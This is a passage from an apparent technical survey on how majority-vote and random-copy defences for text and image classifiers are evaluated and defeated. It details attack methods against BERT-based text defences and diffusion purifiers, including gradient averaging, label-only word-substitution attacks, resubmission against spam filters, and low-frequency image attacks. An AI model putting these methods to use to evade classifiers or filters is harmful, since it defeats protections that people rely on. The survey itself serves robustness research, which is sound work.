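Some attacks in these tests may have succeeded through a lucky draw of random copies, which would make a defence look weaker than it is. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, measured how often a text that fooled the classifier once fools it again. Their defence, Sample Shielding, classifies random samples of a text, each containing 30% of its words, and takes a majority vote.

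In these experiments, the attacker has a full copy of the defended system and runs the attack on that copy. The attacker then submits only the finished text to the real system, which draws fresh samples. With BERT and 100 news items, clean accuracy was 88%. TextFooler reduced it to 48% on the attacker's copy, but accuracy on the same texts was 81% on the real system, so the fresh samples restored 33 of the 40 percentage points lost. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 18% on the attacker's copy and 80% on the real system.

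These results partly offset the concern that votes exaggerate robustness. Many texts that count as successful attacks on MaskPure or RanMASK might fail if resubmitted. But this does not explain the gap between vote share and one-hot voting, because for any given text, a random draw of copies that happens to favour the attack is equally likely under both rules.

Rusert and Srinivasan also found a clear sign that their attacks on the defended system were failing to find texts that would fool it. In a second set of tests, the attacker knew nothing about the defence and attacked the plain classifier. The resulting texts fooled the defended system more often than texts made by attacking the defence itself. On Yelp reviews, for example, BERT with Sample Shielding labelled 69.9% correctly when TextFooler had attacked the plain classifier, and 90% when it had attacked a copy of the full defence.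 The two sets of tests used different numbers of texts and samples, but the same pattern appeared for every classifier and dataset.

Rusert and Srinivasan present this as a strength of the defence, since its random votes mislead the attacker. But an attacker who knows about the defence can still ignore it and attack the plain classifier, so knowing about it cannot reduce the best result available to them. The 90% therefore reflects a poor choice of attack, and the defence's robust accuracy against a sensible attacker is at most about 69.9%. Rusert and Srinivasan did not test averaged scores, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the problem comes from voting and how much from the random samples.

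### Older models and newer defences

All these measurements come from papers published between 2021 and 2024, and the comparisons of averaging with voting used BERT or RoBERTa, which are small and old by current standards. Comparable measurements on newer language models are hard to find, although researchers still build defences that vote. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying large language models, replaces random words with similar ones and takes the most frequent label as the answer. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) applies a majority vote to models that analyse computer code. It argues that most altered copies of a tampered program still get the right label, even if any single copy may not.

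Naseem and colleagues prefer averaged logits to majority voting. But their system combines separately trained models that all see the same input, so it does not show which rule is better for randomly altered copies.

The age of the models matters more for some conclusions than for others. Vote share and one-hot voting choose the same labels whatever the base classifier is, so any gap in robust accuracy between them still measures how hard the search is. The gap between averaging and voting could change a good deal with newer models. If a classifier is very confident, its averaged scores reveal little more to an attacker than its vote shares do, so a small gap would no longer be a sign that the measured robustness is real.

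## Attacks built to succeed against a majority vote

TextFooler stalls when a vote hides the scores, but an evaluator who can run the defended model can ignore the votes and work from the base classifier's scores. Otherwise, the evaluator can use an attack that needs only the label. Researchers have developed the first approach mostly on images and the second on text, but they have rarely tried either on a text defence that votes over random copies.

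### A vote over three different models

In 2020, Devvrit and colleagues knew of no systematic study of white-box attacks on majority votes, so they designed several. They attacked a vote among three separately trained image classifiers, which disagree because each went through a different kind of adversarial training. One was trained with PGD, the standard method, and the other two with the variants TRADES and MART. All three classify the same picture with no random changes, so an attacker knows exactly which votes to change. In a defence that votes over randomised copies, a single network produces every vote, and the votes differ only because of the random changes to the input.

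The tests used CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the MART network alone had a robust accuracy of 54.9%, TRADES 54.1% and PGD 46.9%. Summing the three networks' logits gave 51.9%, below MART or TRADES alone. On the attacked images that the summed logits misclassified, TRADES was right 65.5% of the time and MART 66.8%, but PGD only 48.8%. Most of these images were misclassified by only one network, whose wrong logits were large enough to outweigh those of the other two.

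### Four ways to aim at a vote

Image attacks usually take many small steps along a gradient, which a vote doesn't have. Each of the four attacks that Devvrit and colleagues tried follows the gradient of something else:

1. **Attack the summed logits.** The attacker pretends that the defence adds up the logits, attacks the sum, and then checks whether the image also fools the vote. This was the only method that earlier work had used against votes.
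2. **Attack the weakest model that is still right.** At every step, the attacker looks at the networks that still give the right label and picks the one with the lowest probability for it. The attacker takes one small step against that network and checks the vote again. The target can change from step to step.
3. **Sum the attack losses.** An attack loss measures how far a network is from being fooled. Devvrit and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest wrong logit. In its usual form, at their settings, it stops at zero once a network is fooled, so that network no longer affects the search.
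4. **Attack only a majority.** Two wrong votes out of three are enough, so the attacker applies the third method to each pair of networks and ignores the one left over.

Suppose the networks' margins for the right class are −6, +1 and +2. The sum is −3, which meets the first attack's goal, but the majority vote is still right by two to one. The second attack disregards the network that is already fooled and lowers the +1 margin instead, because fooling one more network is enough to defeat the vote.

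The fourth attack becomes impractical with many voters if the attacker tries every majority. Eleven voters have 462 groups of six, and a hundred have about $10^{29}$ groups of 51.

### How much the choice of attack mattered

| Robust accuracy of the vote | Three different defences | Three TRADES networks |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the summed logits | 65.2% | 58.9% |
| PGD attack on the summed logits | 63.2% | 57.2% |
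| RayS, which sees only labels | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Summed losses, all three networks | 61.3% | 58.6% |
| Summed losses, most effective pair | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| AutoAttack on the weakest correct network | 57.3% | 54.9% |

For the three different defences, switching AutoAttack's target from the summed logits to the weakest correct network lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points. The vote's advantage over its best member, MART, is therefore at most about 2.5 points. Using AutoAttack on the summed logits alone would have suggested an advantage of more than 10 points.

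AutoAttack is normally stronger than plain PGD, but it did worse against the vote when both attacks targeted the sum. Evidently, an attack that is better at fooling the sum isn't necessarily better at fooling the vote.

Devvrit and colleagues included RayS, a label-only attack that uses no gradients, as a check on the others. If it succeeds more often than a gradient attack, the gradient attack must be missing images that fool the model. The weakest-network attack passes this check easily. AutoAttack on the summed logits fails it for the three different defences, but not for the three TRADES networks. The sum is a better substitute for the vote when the voters are alike, because a change that fools one then tends to fool the others. For pairs of networks, Devvrit and colleagues compared the direction of the best change against each, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.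 Two TRADES networks scored 0.49, and a TRADES network paired with a PGD one scored 0.20.

Even 57.3% is an upper limit on the vote's robustness, because the table reports each attack separately, while an attacker can run every attack on every image and keep whichever works. The figure for pairs also comes from the single most effective pair, so trying all three pairs on each image could only lower it.

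Voting helped most when one member was much weaker than the rest. Among five defences with nearly equal robust accuracy, the best summed trio that Devvrit and colleagues tested reached 57.9% and the best voting trio 59.2%. With three TRADES networks, summing the logits did better, at 56.4% against 54.9% for voting. The TRADES case is the closest to voting over copies of one input, which all pass through the same network, and it gives no reason to expect votes to beat averages. It is only a loose guide, because it has just three voters and the two rules faced different attacks.

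### Fooling many voters by attacking a few

An attacker may not need to target a majority of the voters. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, Liang and Samavi (2021) took a vote over 50 similar networks. They made separate adversarial changes against two or three of the networks and added the changes together. On MNIST, the vote's accuracy fell to 66.3% with two changes and 22.2% with three. On CIFAR-10, three changes lowered it only from 95.0% to 88.9%.

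These were small tests on 20 or 30 images, and the changes had no fixed limit. With three combined, the changes that fooled the vote on MNIST averaged about 30% of the size of the image, and those that failed averaged about 12%. The results show that errors can spread from a few voters to many, but we can't compare them with Devvrit and colleagues' percentages.

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) raises the same concern about 14 networks, each trained on images altered by a different reversible transformation. An attacker can find the network whose adversarial images most often fool the others and attack only that one.

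### Averaging over random draws

A majority vote removes the gradient an attacker would follow, and fresh random alterations to the input make any substitute noisy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences whose gradients are missing, too noisy or otherwise useless, although inputs that fool the model still exist.

Attackers have overcome obfuscated gradients before. Liang and Samavi describe defensive distillation, a training method that shrank the gradient of a network's final probabilities until attacks stopped making progress. Carlini and Wagner defeated it by using the logits instead.

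The usual remedy for random alterations is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws. If $A_j(x)$ is the $j$-th random copy, $y$ the right class and $\ell$ the attack loss, the attacker follows

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(A_j(x)),y\big)$$

and makes $K$ new copies at every step. Here $f$ has to supply scores, not just a label. Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the loss by 1 unit on average, but that this effect has a standard deviation of 5 across copies. If the effects are roughly normal, a single copy shows the right direction for that pixel only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 copies raises this to 84%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. The price is computation: an attack of 150 steps with 100 copies each needs 15,000 gradients per image.

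Liang and Samavi added noise to the input instead of the logits because an attacker could average away noise in the logits. With this noise, the vote's accuracy on MNIST under three combined changes rose from 22.2% to 72.2%. But an attacker can average over input noise too. The average shows how the network behaves on noisy images, which decides the label, even though it doesn't recover the clean image's logits. Liang and Samavi do not report such an attack, so some of the 50-point gain may have come from the noise misleading the attacker's search.

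Gaussian noise lets the gradient pass through to the image, but masking and refilling words does not, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. A text attacker can average scores instead of gradients, by running the base classifier on many masked copies of each candidate text and giving TextFooler the mean score. The attacker then tests the finished text against the real system's vote.

Gietz and Kalita could have tested the voting version of MaskPure on the texts that fooled the version with averaged scores. Instead, they generated new texts for each version, which they describe as the more challenging test. Generating new texts is usually more challenging, but not when the version under attack doesn't reveal the information that the search for those texts depends on.

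### Smooth stand-ins for the vote

The average score is only one possible substitute for the vote. With two classes, let $m_j$ be the logit margin of copy $j$. A smooth version of the vote share is

$$s_\tau(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+e^{-m_j/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=1$ this is the averaged probability. A smaller $\tau$ makes it behave more like the vote share, and a larger $\tau$ makes it behave more like the average margin.

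The choice of $\tau$ determines which copies the attacker works on. The table shows how strongly each of four copies influences the next step. It includes cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which many attackers try to increase.

| Margin of the copy | Summed logits | Average cross-entropy | Averaged probabilities, $\tau=1$ | Sharper stand-in, $\tau=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
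| +1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.071 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.235 | 0.420 |
| −4 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

The right class leads by three votes to one, and the easiest way to beat it is to flip the copies at +1 and +0.5. Cross-entropy puts most of its weight on the copy that already votes for a wrong class, whereas averaged probabilities concentrate on the two that need to flip. The sharper stand-in matches the real vote even more closely, but it gives almost no signal when every margin is large, so an attacker might start with a high $\tau$ and then lower it.

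If the defence uses the same random alterations every time, the attacker can concentrate on particular copies, for example the six out of 11 with the smallest margins. If the defence makes new copies for every query, the attacker has to lower the right class's share over all possible copies, and a share just below half does not fool the vote reliably. With two classes and 11 copies, a text fools the vote 63% of the time if that share is 0.45, and 92% of the time if it is 0.30.

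These attacks are still needed when a classifier has a good certificate. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran black-box attacks on image classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an input. They found a major mismatch between the settings that gave strong certificates and those that stopped the attacks without reducing accuracy too much.

### Ranking words with the base classifier

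The text attack in *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) restores only part of the missing signal. Wang and Jia attacked a voting defence so that they could identify which words had caused it to fail. They modelled the defence on RanMASK, with BERT as the base classifier, 80% of the words masked and 1,000 copies by default.

TextFooler's usual method of ranking the words in a 44-word news item would take 44,000 runs of the base classifier if each vote used 1,000 copies. Wang and Jia instead ranked the words on the undefended base classifier, which takes about 44 runs, and assumed the same words would matter to the vote. They also dropped TextFooler's check that the altered text still means roughly the same as the original.

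| | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 79.0% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| Attack success rate | 92.0% | 56.0% | 87.5% |
| Average number of words changed | 2.5 | 14.3 | 11.0 |

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, ordinary TextFooler had succeeded on only about half of the news items when RanMASK used votes and masked 90% of the words. The new ranking can't account for all of the difference, because Wang and Jia also masked fewer words and used ten times as many copies. With more copies, the vote shares move in smaller steps and vary less from run to run.

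Dropping the meaning check probably also helped the attack a great deal. Eleven changed words are about a quarter of a typical news item. In one of Wang and Jia's examples, "its directors approved steps to reduce its financial ties" became "its manager sanctioned stairs to subdue its financial connect". A human reader might not confidently give such a text its original label. The experiment shows that an attacker can overturn a vote over 1,000 masked copies, but not that a rewording that keeps the meaning can do so.

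### Text attacks that need only the label

A label-only attack avoids the problem of flat scores by starting from a text that already fools the classifier. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, proceed as follows:

1. They replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. The resulting text is usually a poor imitation of the original.
2. They put the original words back one at a time, starting with the word that brings the text closest to the original meaning. They keep each restored word only if the label stays wrong.
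3. For the words that are still changed, they look for synonyms closer in meaning to the original, again keeping the label wrong. Then they return to the second step.

The attacker can measure similarity of meaning on their own computer, without querying the classifier, and use it to guide the search. They query the classifier only to check whether the label is still wrong, and one-hot votes show this as well as any other output does.

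The first step replaces words at random, and the later steps reduce the number of changed words. In attacks on WordCNN, a small news-topic classifier, random replacement alone changed 43.5% of the words, while the full method changed 8.8%. Against BERT on AG News, with a limit of 1,000 queries per text, the attack reduced accuracy to 2.8% and changed 11.0% of the words in the texts where it succeeded.

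Earlier attacks follow the same plan but search differently. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) keeps a population of fooling texts, then mutates and recombines them, which takes many queries. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) needs fewer because it keeps a single text. It represents each replaced word as a shift between two word vectors, tries small random variations and moves towards those that preserve more of the meaning. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also learns which words matter from the changes that flip the label of a fooling text. Such changes are rare around the original text but common near the boundary between two classes.

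Ye and colleagues also ran TextFooler with labels alone, but started it from a text that the model already misclassified. BERT's accuracy on AG News was again 2.8%, though TextFooler changed 19.0% of the words, against 15.8% for TextHoaxer. TextFooler's difficulty with one-hot output therefore comes largely from the text it starts with.

The 2.8% should be read with caution because all these methods start with the same random step, which alone determines on how many texts they can fool the classifier, however badly it distorts those texts. A fair comparison has to limit the distortion. Li, Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the similarity in meaning was at least 0.84. HQA-Attack's texts for BERT on AG News averaged 0.738 on a similar measure, so many would probably not have counted.

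The number of queries depends mainly on how many words the attacker has to restore. If the random start changed 19 words of a 44-word news item, one pass of the second step takes between 19 and 190 queries. If it changed 64 words of a long review, the worst case is 2,080, which is more than the budget. *LimeAttack* (2023) criticises such methods for needing many queries and depending on their starting text, and builds its attack from the original text instead. Building from the original might be a disadvantage against a one-sided vote, where small changes to the original rarely affect the label.

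### Label-only attacks on random votes

There seems to be no published test of these attacks on MaskPure or a similar vote over masked copies, although one may exist. When Li, Xu and colleagues complained in 2021 about the lack of effective attacks on votes, Maheshwary and colleagues had already published an attack that needs only labels. There were several more by the time Gietz and Kalita repeated the complaint in 2024. The list has kept growing, and *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) also cites HyGloadAttack, FastTextDodger and TextCheater.

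Liu and colleagues attacked some defended models, all of them specially trained to resist attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues list one of these defences, DNE, among those that combine several predictions, but Liu and colleagues treat it only as a training method and do not describe a vote.

The closest available experiment concerns a defence that adds random noise to BERT's internal layers. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that a label-only attack left plain BERT with a robust accuracy of 58.3%. Adding increasing amounts of noise raised this to 78.8%, 83.3% and 85.7%. The paper explains that noise sometimes produces a wrong label by chance, which the attack counts as a success, so the attack continues from a text that the model would usually label correctly.

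A vote over 11 fresh copies would cause the same confusion. Suppose restoring a word raises the right class's true share to 0.60, so the text no longer fools the smoothed classifier. The vote still gives the wrong label about 25% of the time, and when it does, the attack keeps the restored word. If the attack tests ten such restorations, it will accept at least one about 94% of the time.

The attacker can repeat each query and take the most common label. In this example, sending each query nine times reduces the chance of a wrong answer from 25% to about 5%. A 1,000-query attack then needs 9,000 queries, and MaskPure would have to mask, refill and classify 99,000 copies for every text under attack. Computing time had already restricted Gietz and Kalita's tests on IMDB, so it may be one reason why such a test is missing.

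## Majority votes over purified images

The test that is missing for text has been run on images. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attacked classifiers that take a majority vote over several randomised copies of a picture. The copies come from diffusion purification, which adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. The attacker has full access to the system, including the scores on every copy, so hidden scores cannot explain why an attack fails.

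### How purification makes the copies

Kassis and colleagues tested two established purifiers. The first, DiffPure, mixes the picture $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon.$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, 100 of them at the standard setting for CIFAR-10. The noise should mask the attacker's change, and the model, which has learned what natural pictures look like, should restore a clean version. Lee and Kim (2023) point out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place and too much destroys what the picture shows. The second purifier, GDMP, steers each step back towards the input to preserve its content, and on CIFAR-10 it repeats the whole process four times.

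Purification adds new noise each time, so purifying an image twice gives two slightly different results, which the classifier may label differently. The usual system purifies once and accepts the resulting label.

Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker can steer the purifier, which earlier work mostly treated as a fixed filter that an attacker could only try to evade. The diffusion model is itself a neural network whose output depends on the input, so an attacker who follows the gradient back through the whole process can push the purifier towards images that the classifier mislabels. Kassis and colleagues prove that an ordinary gradient attack already does this, but the proof doesn't establish how large a change the attacker needs, which only experiments can show.

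### One copy, the worst copy or the majority

Let $q$ be the probability that a purified copy of a tampered picture gets the wrong label. There are three common ways to decide whether the attack has succeeded:

- **Single purification:** the one copy is wrong, which has probability $q$.
- **Worst of $N$:** at least one of $N$ copies is wrong, which has probability $1-(1-q)^N$.
- **Majority of $N$:** the most common label among $N$ copies is wrong. With two classes and an odd $N$, the probability is

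$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}q^k(1-q)^{N-k}.$$

With 11 copies, the three measures give very different answers for the same picture:

| Single copy wrong | At least one of 11 wrong | Majority of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 98% | 7.8% |
| 45% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 75% |

(With more than two classes, the wrong votes can split, so the majority figures are upper limits.)

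A majority vote lowers the error rate when most copies are classified correctly and raises it when most are misclassified. For example, it cuts an error rate of 30% per copy to 8%, but raises one of 60% to 75%. Adding copies strengthens both effects. With 128 copies, the vote is wrong about once in a million times at an error rate of 30%, and about 99% of the time at 60%. The attacker therefore needs a single change that fools the classifier on more than half of all possible copies. Once they have one, adding copies makes the attack more likely to succeed.

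Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already used worst of 10 to measure the risk from attackers who need to succeed only once, for example to log in. The measure is harsh even without an attack. On untampered CIFAR-10 pictures, their DiffPure system labelled 91.0% of individual copies correctly but got all ten copies right for only 76.6% of pictures. The baseline for judging a low worst-of-10 figure is therefore 76.6%, not the usual clean accuracy of about 90%.

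Wang and colleagues also report the average accuracy over all copies, which doesn't determine the accuracy of a majority vote. If every picture has an error rate of 40%, the average accuracy is 60% and a vote over 11 copies is right about 75% of the time. If 40% of the pictures are always misclassified and the rest never are, the average accuracy and the vote's accuracy are both 60%.

### Submitting the same picture again

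A vote that usually resists a picture may still fail if the attacker keeps sending it. At an error rate of 30%, one vote over 11 copies fails 7.8% of the time. If each submission draws fresh copies, the chance that at least one of 50 submissions fools the vote is

$$1-(1-0.078)^{50}\approx 0.98.$$

A login page that locks the account after ten attempts lowers this to about 56%. Kassis and colleagues note that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can retry as often as they like. Voting over more copies helps here, provided the error rate per copy is well below one half.

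In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor". They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each of their CIFAR-10 test pictures and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. With enough attempts, even votes over 100 copies were less accurate than a system that used the same noise every time.

Fixing the random seed stops an attacker from benefiting by resubmitting an input, but it lets them target particular copies. Lucas and colleagues compared fixed and fresh noise on DiffPure, with one purification per query. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three matched fresh noise. These figures came from DiffPure's original attack code, which later work found to be weak, so they are more useful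 for comparing the settings than for judging how robust DiffPure is.

### Crude gradients and exact ones

To attack a purifier properly, an attacker must compute how a change to the original picture affects the classifier after a hundred or so denoising steps. Storing every intermediate result takes too much memory, so researchers used shortcuts. The crudest, BPDA, runs the real purifier but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. The attacker learns which changes to the purified picture would fool the classifier, but not how to alter the original so that the purifier produces them.

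Lee and Kim had shown that evaluating with BPDA can overstate a purifier's robustness. They followed the gradient through a version of the purifier with fewer steps and tested a single purification. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 81.5% under BPDA to 46.8%, and GDMP's from 75.6% to 24.1%.

Kassis and colleagues stored only the picture at each step and recomputed the rest when needed, which gives the exact gradient. Others had tried this before, but their code had mistakes. One was a tiny rounding difference between the time steps used to purify the picture and those used to compute the gradient. In a test at DiffPure's standard setting, this difference caused an error in the gradient as large as the gradient itself.

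The main experiment used AutoAttack on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures, allowing it to change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack averaged gradients over ten purified copies of each picture, and the defence took a majority vote over ten.

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 10 copies | DiffPure, worst of 10 | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of 10 | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
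| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

An evaluator who relied on BPDA would have estimated the robustness of the vote over DiffPure copies at almost twice its actual value. The correction is larger for the majority (32.8 points) than for the worst of ten (15.6 points), and the binomial example suggests why. An attack that raises the error rate per copy from 30% to 60% hardly affects the worst-of-$N$ result, because at least one copy was almost certain to fail anyway. The same increase raises the vote's error rate from 8% to 75%. A weak attack can therefore raise the error rate per copy considerably while the majority vote still looks safe.

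The results on ImageNet were similar. With a limit of 4 levels per pixel and votes over eight copies, majority-vote accuracy was between 29.7% and 32.8% for the three combinations of classifier and purifier tested.

The most extreme case of a missing gradient is *MimicDiffusion* (2023), a purifier that builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The paper reports the best results against several strong attacks, with robust accuracies of about 92% on CIFAR-10. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. Without that step, no gradient reaches the input picture. Kassis and colleagues restored this step and used 128 copies. Majority accuracy was then 25.8% with one classifier and 27.7% with another, and worst-of-128 accuracy was below 5% with both.

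### How much the vote adds

The gap between 17.2% and 39.5% for DiffPure does not measure the benefit of voting, because the two figures use different definitions of a successful attack. It is more informative to vary the number of copies:

| Copies | DiffPure, worst of $N$ | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of $N$ | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
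| 128 | 17.6% | 47.7% | 5.5% | 32.8% |

Compared with a single purification, a vote over 128 copies adds 12.5 points for DiffPure and 24.2 for GDMP, even though the attacker was better informed in these tests, averaging gradients over 128 copies instead of ten. For DiffPure, about 18% of the pictures were classified correctly in all 128 copies, and 48% were classified correctly in most copies. The difference of about 30 points roughly represents pictures on which the attack caused errors in some copies but not most, and a vote still classifies these correctly.

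Some of the gain may come from removing attacks that succeed by chance. The attacks run for up to 100 steps and stop as soon as they succeed, so they presumably check the vote at every step. Suppose an attack gets stuck at a 30% chance of fooling the classifier on each copy. Six or more of ten fresh copies will then be misclassified about 4.7% of the time, so the chance of at least one failed vote in 100 checks is 99%. Counting that as a successful attack is fair if the attacker can resubmit, but it understates how often the vote would resist a single submission of the final picture. With 128 copies, chance matters only for pictures already close to a tie.

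These experiments include no version that averages the scores, so the gain comes from using many copies, and counting votes may have added nothing. Kassis and colleagues also give no error bars. With 256 pictures, a robust accuracy of 39.5% has a margin of error of about six points, so the large gaps are reliable, but gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

Purification time grows more slowly than the number of copies, because a graphics card can purify many at once. On an Nvidia A100, purifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128. Each step of the attack with 128 copies took about 53 seconds, or almost an hour and a half for 100 steps on a single picture.

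### Weaknesses that only some copies share

Wang and colleagues argue that attacks on purifiers fail for a different reason, which is that copies of the same picture can need incompatible changes. If raising a pixel fools one group of copies and lowering it fools another, the average gradient is close to zero and the attacker makes no progress on either group. After Wang and colleagues ran their attack, 33% to 46% of the pictures, depending on the purifier, fooled the classifier on some of ten copies but not all.

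Their attack, DiffHammer, therefore looks for the largest group of copies that a single change could fool. At each step it estimates how likely each copy is to belong to that group and gives more weight to the gradients of likely members. It sends the combined gradient back through only one representative purification, which cuts computation roughly tenfold. By the worst-of-10 measure, DiffHammer reduced accuracy to 22.7% for DiffPure and 27.5% for GDMP, compared with 31.1% and 36.9% under PGD, which averages over all copies.

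Kassis and colleagues found an error in DiffHammer's gradient code. Ordinary AutoAttack with exact gradients already does better than the published DiffHammer results. With exact gradients for both attacks, the majority vote over DiffPure copies kept 38.3% accuracy against DiffHammer and 39.5% against AutoAttack, a difference of three images. DiffHammer was clearly the weaker attack on GDMP, where accuracy was 25.4% against DiffHammer and 16.8% against AutoAttack.

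They take this as evidence against the idea that copies fall into fixed groups. It may instead be that DiffHammer's goal suits the worst-of-$N$ measure better than a vote. Suppose one change would fool 40% of the copies and an incompatible change would fool another 35%. An attacker who concentrates on the first group will almost certainly find a wrong label among 11 copies, but will win the vote only about 25% of the time. The results for both purifiers fit this explanation. On DiffPure, DiffHammer reduced worst-of-10 accuracy to 10.2% and AutoAttack to 17.2%, though the two were almost level on the majority vote. On GDMP, they were almost level by worst of 10, at 7.8% and 7.0%, and DiffHammer did worse only on the majority vote. However, Kassis and colleagues attribute small worst-of-10 differences between the attacks to chance.

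### Smooth changes that survive the noise

AutoAttack chooses the change to each pixel separately, so neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions. Kassis and colleagues argue that the purifier's random noise easily masks such changes, and that an attack on a vote should change whole neighbourhoods of pixels together. They call this a low-frequency attack, because the change varies gradually across the picture.

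A simplified calculation shows the advantage of a smooth change. Suppose the purifier used only the average brightness of a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the noise shifted each pixel independently with a standard deviation of 25 levels. The noise would shift the patch's average by only about 5 levels. If an attacker raised 13 of the pixels by 8 levels and lowered the other 12 by 8, the average would move by about 0.3 levels, too little to stand out from the noise. Raising all 25 pixels by 8 would move it by the full 8 levels in every noisy copy. A real purifier is much more complicated, but it too has to separate the original picture from the noise, and a smooth change looks more like part of the original.

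The attack adapts UnMarker, a method that two of the three researchers had developed for removing hidden watermarks from images. It first adds a change $\delta$ to the picture, then passes the result through a chain of filters, $F_\theta$. Each filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights $\theta$ differ from pixel to pixel, and the attack learns them together with $\delta$ by minimising

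$$\ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta)\big)+c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,F_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-0.05,\;0\big\}.$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label on the purified copies. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person by comparing a neural network's representations of them. An LPIPS distance of up to 0.05 adds no penalty, and beyond that the large constant $c$ pushes the picture back towards the original. The attack accepts only pictures within the 0.05 limit.

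| Robust accuracy, majority vote | AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, 128 copies | 47.7% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP, 128 copies | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, 8 copies | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, GDMP, 8 copies | 32.8% | 0.4% |

(The ImageNet rows are for the classifier DeiT-S.)

The low-frequency attack left accuracy no higher than 3.1%, or eight pictures out of 256, in any of the ten tests. Luck can't explain the CIFAR-10 results, because a vote over 128 copies rarely fails unless the classifier misclassifies about half of all possible copies. Luck may have helped the attack on ImageNet, where the vote had only eight copies. Training the classifier on adversarial examples did not help the defence. With DiffPure on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained this way kept an accuracy of 0.8%.

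A majority vote protects a classifier when the random alterations make different copies fail for different reasons. If a single change to the image fools most of the copies, adding more copies does not help. Purification is especially vulnerable to such a change because every copy starts from the whole tampered image, as it does with plain Gaussian noise.

The table's two columns use different threat models, however. AutoAttack had to keep every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, while the low-frequency attack had to keep the picture looking similar and could change individual pixels by more. The drop from 47.7% to 3.1% therefore reflects both the smoothness of the change and the looser limit on its size. A low-frequency attack that obeyed AutoAttack's limit would separate the two effects, but Kassis and colleagues don't report one.

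They also defeated the votes on both datasets with StAdv, an older attack that shifts pixels to new positions. This suggests that the looser limit matters a good deal. They rejected StAdv because it visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures. Their own attack avoids such damage only as far as LPIPS matches human judgement, and they took the 0.05 threshold from earlier research without testing it on people themselves. Even so, a real attacker has no reason to respect a limit on each pixel if people don't notice the change.

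### A purifier that may resist

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran the low-frequency attack independently in *TARO* and confirmed that it defeats standard purification. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0.0% with both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser. It stayed at 90.1% with their own purifier and 85.4% with their earlier one, AAOpt.

Both adjust the picture through many small optimisation steps instead of denoising it once. They also use a learned model of adversarial changes to help separate the attacker's change from the picture. TARO also combines the diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. The estimates at heavy noise give a rough picture with less of the attacker's change, and those at light noise restore the detail. If this works as intended, it removes the weakness that most copies share, which a vote cannot do.

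The evidence is still thin. Wesego and Rooshenas tested 64 pictures three times, with 20 random samples for the attack. It is also hard to compute gradients through optimisation loops, and they found that leaving out part of the gradient can greatly inflate the measured robustness. They checked for this with other attacks, including one in which AutoAttack followed the full purification process on 128 pictures and accuracy was 87.5%. But they were testing their own defence, and MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy was also above 90% until another group corrected the gradients.

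## Voting when the model writes text instead of choosing a label

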